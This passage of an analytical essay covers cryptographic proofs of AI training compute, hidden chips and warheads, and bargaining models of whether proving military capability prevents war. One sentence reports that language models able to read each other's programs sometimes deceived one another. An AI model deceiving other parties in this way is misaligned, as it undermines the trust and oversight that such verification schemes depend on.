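1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the model's design, the training data, the starting weights, and limits such as a maximum number of operations.
2. An auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
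3. As training continues, the developer publishes hashes of its intermediate results at every step. Devices that belong to the auditor record hashes of the data travelling between the machines.
4. The auditor picks steps and results at random, and the developer proves that they are correct.

Each proof also adds the operations in that step to a running total and shows that the total is within the limit. The developer produces all the records except those from the auditor's devices, so without these devices it could invent a consistent set of records for a training run that never happened.

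The auditor keeps the work manageable by checking a random sample of 4,605 entries in a table of results. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. The auditor would almost certainly miss a single wrong entry in a table of millions, but a developer couldn't hide much extra computation that way.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly because the chips must add numbers in a fixed order so that rounding gives the same result every time. They think a working version is about three years away. It depends on solving thirteen open problems, and the riskiest is proving backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each weight during training. Nobody has done this for a full language model with the arithmetic AI chips normally use, and failure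 could force a redesign.

The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, all of which are increasingly common in the most advanced systems. And it can't observe data moving between chips inside a single machine.

### Undeclared data centres and undeclared warheads

Even a perfect proof of training would cover only the training runs that the developer declared. A state could validly prove that one model stayed below the limit and still train a far larger one at a site unknown to auditors.

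A country could exceed the European threshold by hiding only a small share of its chips. Suppose it owns 2 million Nvidia H100s and declares 1.9 million. At typical efficiency, the other 100,000 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, ten times that threshold. An auditor would have to account for more than 95 per cent of the country's chips to be sure of detecting the hidden ones.

Warheads present the same problem. With a template that both sides accept, an inspector can confirm that 500 containers each hold a genuine warhead, but cannot tell from the measurements whether another 50 are in a bunker elsewhere. The inspector could compare the state's declared weapons with the amount of plutonium it has produced, but small errors in the records matter here too. If a state has made 50 tonnes and the records are accurate to within 1 per cent, half a tonne could be missing, which is enough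 for about 60 warheads at 8 kilograms each.

Finding what a state hasn't declared takes other evidence, such as satellite images, electricity use, sales records and informants. Treaties can help by giving inspectors more access. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which audits nuclear material, visits sites and, since 1997, has taken environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting one member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another, but no member has ever done so.

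## Does proving a capability make a coercive threat work?

Even if a state could prove any capability it had, its rival would still have to decide whether to give in. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives a standard account of why such confrontations end in fighting, and this account suggests how much a proof would help.

Fearon asks why states fight when war is costly and both sides would do better to agree in advance on roughly the division that a war would produce. If state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, A should accept any share above p − c_A, and B should concede any share up to p + c_B. Every division between those limits is better for both than fighting.

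He finds two main reasons why rational states might miss such a deal. First, they can't trust each other to keep it. Second, each has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to misstate it. If two states are dividing $100, war costs each $20, and each is certain it would win, neither will settle for less than $80. They could correct this mistake by sharing what they know, but a weak state would also claim to be strong, so neither believes the other's claim of strength.

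Japan faced this problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, so they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it merely said so. Explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan, and Japan attacked instead.

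### What a perfect proof would change

In a simple version of Fearon's model, a challenger demands a share of a prize worth 1. If the target refuses, they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 0.1. The challenger wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.5 if it is weak. The challenger knows whether it is strong, but the target thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it is.

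Against a strong challenger, war is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the target, so it would accept any demand up to 0.9. Against a weak one, war is worth 0.4, so it would accept up to 0.6. If it can't tell them apart, it has to use the average chance of losing, which is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.

War is then worth 0.28 to the target, so it accepts demands up to 0.72. A weak challenger does very well with 0.72. A strong one gets less than its strength would justify, but still slightly more than the 0.7 it could expect from war.

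With a perfect proof that reveals nothing else, the strong challenger can demand 0.9. The weak one can't give such a proof, so the target infers that it is weak and concedes only 0.6. The target still keeps 0.28 on average, since it keeps 0.1 two times in five and 0.4 the rest of the time. The proof moves value from weak challengers to strong ones, but it doesn't prevent a war, because there would have been no war without it.

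A proof would prevent a war if the target were more sceptical. Suppose the target thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the challenger is strong. It then accepts demands up to 0.66, but a strong challenger expects 0.7 from war and would rather fight. A proof lets the challenger get 0.9 peacefully. The target keeps 0.1, the same as it would expect from war, so the challenger gains the whole 0.2 that the two sides save by not fighting.

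A strong challenger without a proof can also try to reveal its strength by taking a risk. Suppose it demands 0.9, and the target refuses such demands 60 per cent of the time. A weak challenger that made the same demand would get 0.9 if the target accepted and a war worth 0.4 to it if the target refused. That averages 0.6, no better than an honest demand. A strong challenger would average 0.78, which is better than 0.72, but it would run a 60 per cent chance of war. This is Fearon's explanation of why rational states sometimes risk a war that neither wants. A signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state might not want to send it. A cryptographic proof can reveal strength without the risk of war, because a weak state can't produce one.

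### When proof helps the target adapt

So far, the proof has had no downside for the challenger. Suppose it helps the target prepare, which lowers the strong challenger's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6. The target will then accept demands only up to 0.7. The challenger would have got 0.72 without the proof, so it does better to stay silent.

In general, if the proof reduces the challenger's chance of winning by L, the most it can demand is 0.9 − L. This equals 0.72 when L is 0.18, so proving pays only if the loss is smaller than that. For other numbers, the break-even loss is

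L = (1 − q) × (p_strong − p_weak),

where q is the chance the target already gives to the challenger being strong. Here it is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If the target were already 90 per cent sure, the break-even loss would be only 0.03, because there would be little doubt left to remove. (A challenger that would otherwise take the gamble worth 0.78 should accept a loss of no more than 0.12.)

If the loss is more than 0.2, proving the capability is worse for a strong challenger than even fighting a war with the secret intact, which is worth 0.7. The capabilities that are easiest to counter are therefore the ones a state has most reason to use by surprise.

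Zero-knowledge methods can help by reducing what the challenger loses by proving the capability. Suppose the challenger would lose 0.25 by demonstrating a software exploit, because the target could then fix the flaw, but 0.1 by giving a proof that names only the program. The demonstration isn't worthwhile, but the proof lets the challenger demand 0.8. The loss rarely falls to zero, because the target still learns what is being proved and that a solution exists.

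### What states reveal in practice

Green and Long found that states are more willing to reveal a capability that has substitutes and is hard to counter. Both conditions keep L small. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast about their research, Long says he expects a capability to stay secret forever if it is unique and easy to counter.

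Green and Long give an example of each extreme. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. It kept the programme secret because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But in 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures and encryption.

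The United States became more open about its ability to track Soviet submarines as it came to expect less harm from disclosure. It hid the ability in the 1960s, but by the 1980s it was confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew they needed to. Navy leaders then discussed the ability openly in Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the obstacle was too great to overcome.

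Long is less optimistic about revealing a capability in the middle of a crisis, which is when a coercer would most want to. The rival might back down, fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. The coercer would then have gained only those two years, unless it could lock in its gains. This problem does not arise in the one-round model, because the challenger keeps whatever share it wins.

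Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state can reveal some facts about a weapon and conceal others. For example, a navy can let others know that it can hit ships accurately from a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. He also notes that a weapon may perform badly if it is so secret that its users never practise with it realistically, so a state that stays silent may have a lower chance of winning than it thinks.

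Arms control involves a similar trade-off, except that a state has to show that it is not building something. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models one state that might arm and another that wants to monitor it. In the model, a deal requires inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

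They find this trade-off in several arms races, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which states could count by spying. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had stopped its banned weapons programmes, because it thought the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

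A zero-knowledge measurement could have helped with part of this. It can hide a warhead's design from an inspector, but the inspector still has to visit the site, and Iraq was worried about foreigners seeing its military and security facilities. The two sides also have to want an agreement, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out.

### When silence becomes an admission

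In the model, the technology for proving strength hurts a weak challenger even if that challenger never uses it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the general result, known as unravelling, in separate papers in 1981. If anyone can easily prove the truth and nobody can fake a proof, then under a range of conditions everyone eventually acts as if all the facts were public.

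Suppose a challenger's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. If nobody proves anything, the target assumes the average of 0.65 and accepts demands up to 0.75. A challenger with a chance of 0.8 can get 0.9 by proving it, so it does. The target then knows that a silent challenger has a chance of at most 0.7, and the average falls to 0.6. This gives the challenger with 0.7 a reason to prove its chance, and then the one with 0.6. Only the challenger with 0.5 stays silent, so the target can infer its chance without proof.

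Unravelling can also push a state to prove something it would rather keep secret. Suppose giving a proof reduces what the strong challenger in the earlier model can demand by 0.19, to 0.71. If the target doesn't treat silence as evidence of strength or weakness, the challenger prefers to stay silent and get 0.72. But if the target expects every strong challenger to offer a proof, it will treat a silent challenger as weak and concede only 0.6. The strong challenger then has to prove its strength or fight.

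*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds a similar danger in a different setting, where a party that can disclose evidence may end up worse off than if it could not.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several reasons from earlier research why unravelling doesn't always happen. Disclosure may harm the party making it, for example if the proof helps the target adapt. The audience may also be unsure whether the silent party could have proved anything.

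That doubt is likely to be common, since it is much easier for a state to prove that it can break codes than to prove that it can disable an air defence. Suppose only half of all strong challengers have a capability they can prove. Of every 100 challengers, 20 are strong and offer a proof, 20 are strong but can't, and 60 are weak. The target therefore gives a silent challenger a 25 per cent chance of being strong, down from 40 per cent before proofs existed, and accepts demands up to 0.675. A strong challenger that can't prove its strength would rather fight for 0.7, whereas before proofs existed it would have settled for 0.72. A technology that can prove only some capabilities could therefore make war more likely when a challenger's strength lies in a capability it can't prove.

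Unravelling can also fail when states don't all want to look strong. The longer version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a result that guarantees unravelling if there is no cycle of types that want to pass for one another. Such a cycle can arise when a weak state wants to look strong to win concessions, while a strong one planning a surprise attack wants to look weak. The target then has no single worst case to assume about a silent state.

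A party may choose not to prove something even when proof is free and reliable. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe an auction in which two firms each pay their bid whether they win or lose. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals how much it values the prize, although each could prove it.

### Disclosure with conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton focus mainly on cases where a party can't prove its strength without also exposing a weakness. In their example, one country knows whether its army is strong, and another has to decide how much territory to offer it. The first country also has a weak point in one of two places. If it lets inspectors assess its army, they will learn where the weak point is, and the other country can gain from a sneak attack there. Without that information, an attack isn't worth the risk of choosing the wrong place.

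With the numbers used earlier, the uninformed country could offer 0.7, which its opponent would accept whether its army was strong or weak, and keep 0.3. Or it could offer 0.4, which only an opponent with a weak army would accept. The lower offer gives it a 60% chance of keeping 0.6 and a 40% chance of a war worth 0.1 to it, for an average of 0.4. That is more than 0.3, so it makes the lower offer, and an opponent with a strong army fights. If that opponent revealed its strength, it would be offered 0.7, exactly what the war is worth to it, but would then face a sneak attack. It therefore doesn't reveal its strength, and the war happens even though a proof was available.

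A conditional promise would avoid this war. The strong country agrees to inspections only if the other country commits to offering 0.8 and to not attacking the weak point. Each side then gets 0.1 more than it would from the war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a much more general result. Each party submits a device, a binding set of instructions that can depend on the other devices. For example, the instructions might be to disclose the party's secret to the others and carry out the plan if they have submitted the agreed devices, and otherwise to disclose nothing to any party that deviated and to punish it. With such devices, the parties can sustain any outcome that they could jointly bring about and that gives each at least what it could secure against such punishment. This includes every efficient outcome, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

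Computer programs could also act as the devices, by simulating one another before deciding what to do. To keep the simulations from going on forever, each program has a small chance of cooperating without simulating the others first. If that chance is 1 per cent, a party that cheats can gain at most about 2 per cent of the game's largest payoff on average.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that disclosures cannot be faked, commitments are binding, and each party can verify that the others' devices really control what they do. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems can do this today. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says it may also be impractical to make agents reveal their strategies or source code. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), experiments in which language models could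 read each other's programs have produced both cooperation and deception.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) suggests that AI agents could inspect private information and then commit to forgetting it. An AI inspector could examine a weapon, report whether it works, and then forget how it works. This would be a new kind of information barrier, with the same problem of getting both sides to trust it.

A zero-knowledge proof may make the conditions unnecessary. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that if the country could reveal its strength without revealing its weak point, it could do so, and the usual unravelling would follow. A proof that hides the witness allows this kind of partial disclosure. Such a proof doesn't help when revealing the statement being proved is itself dangerous. A coercer could offer to name the vulnerable program only if the target promised not to fix it, but the target would have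 a strong incentive to fix it secretly.

### What the proof leaves out

A target that believes the challenger would win may still doubt that the challenger would fight. Suppose a challenger has proved that it is strong, but the target thinks a refusal would lead to an attack only with probability r. The target keeps the whole prize if there is no attack, so it will concede at most 0.9 × r. If r is one half, that is 0.45, which is less than a weak challenger could get if it were certain to attack. Holmes quotes a similar formula from Henry Kissinger, who described deterrence as the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both. Because the terms multiply, proving the capability achieves nothing if the target thinks the challenger has no will to fight.

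In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders largely ignored the warning. They knew Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing. Proving what the Russian army could do would not have shown whether Russia would use it.

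States usually show resolve by doing things a less determined state would be unwilling to do. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. A zero-knowledge proof is a poor signal of this kind, because a strong state can produce one just as easily whether it is hesitant or determined. Demonstrating a secret weapon may show more resolve, because the state sacrifices something valuable by giving its rival a chance to counter the weapon. A proof that protects the secret better is a weaker signal of resolve because the state gives up less.

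The target also needs to believe that giving in will end the threat. A challenger that has received 0.9 still has its capability and could come back for the rest. Suppose the target thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the challenger will return and take everything. Conceding a share x is then worth (1 − x)/2 to the target on average, while war is worth 0.1, so it will concede no more than 0.8. If it thinks the chance is 90 per cent, it will concede nothing and fight. A convincing proof can make this worry worse, since it shows that the challenger could carry out the next threat too.

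If the capability is a software exploit, the challenger could offer to hand it over once the target complies. The target could then fix the flaw, though the challenger might have other exploits. If the challenger had published a commitment to the exploit in advance, the target could check that it had received the same one.

The last problem is shifting power, which in Fearon's model of preventive war can lead to war even without private information. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year, and each side values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's, so owning the prize forever is worth 10. The target's losses from fighting are 1, still a tenth of the total. The challenger would win with probability 0.5 this year, but 0.8 from next year on.

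If the target fights now, it can expect 5 − 1 = 4. If it waits, the most the challenger can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, the challenger will be strong enough to demand 0.9 every year, leaving the target 0.1 a year, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so the target attacks. The challenger would promise to demand less in future, but nothing would make it keep the promise. As Fearon puts it, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily because it fears an attack.

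Secrecy can prevent war in this example. If the target thought the challenger had only a 20 per cent chance of becoming stronger, waiting could be worth up to 4.06. A generous enough offer this year would then prevent the war, but proof that the new capability was coming would start it. A careful coercer would wait until the capability was ready before proving it. However, a state that proves rapidly rising scores for its AI models also helps its rival forecast what those models will be able to do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

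A capability that works only as a surprise can also lead to war, even if both sides know all the facts. Suppose the challenger wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.5 if the target does, and war would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize. The challenger then needs at least 0.7 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and the target needs at least 0.4. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no division gives both sides enough. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case, and thinks a first-strike advantage more often raises the risk of war by narrowing the range of possible deals.

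### Why shared facts still help

Proof can still be useful, because private information and broken promises are separate causes of war, and removing one can be enough to prevent war when the other is weak. The sceptical target in the first model refuses a demand only because it underestimates the challenger, so a proof would prevent the war. It would also spare a strong challenger from mobilising troops or taking some other risk to show its strength.

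The benefit of proving a capability is hard to predict in any particular crisis. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, reducing uncertainty about capabilities could make wars rarer over many crises, even if no one could tell which wars it had prevented.

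A proof of military strength might have helped Japan in its dispute with Russia in 1904. Almost all historians who have studied the war closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had, and Russia held out largely because it thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. But Japan's advantage lay in its intelligence, its planning and the quality of its soldiers, which no one could have written a program to check.
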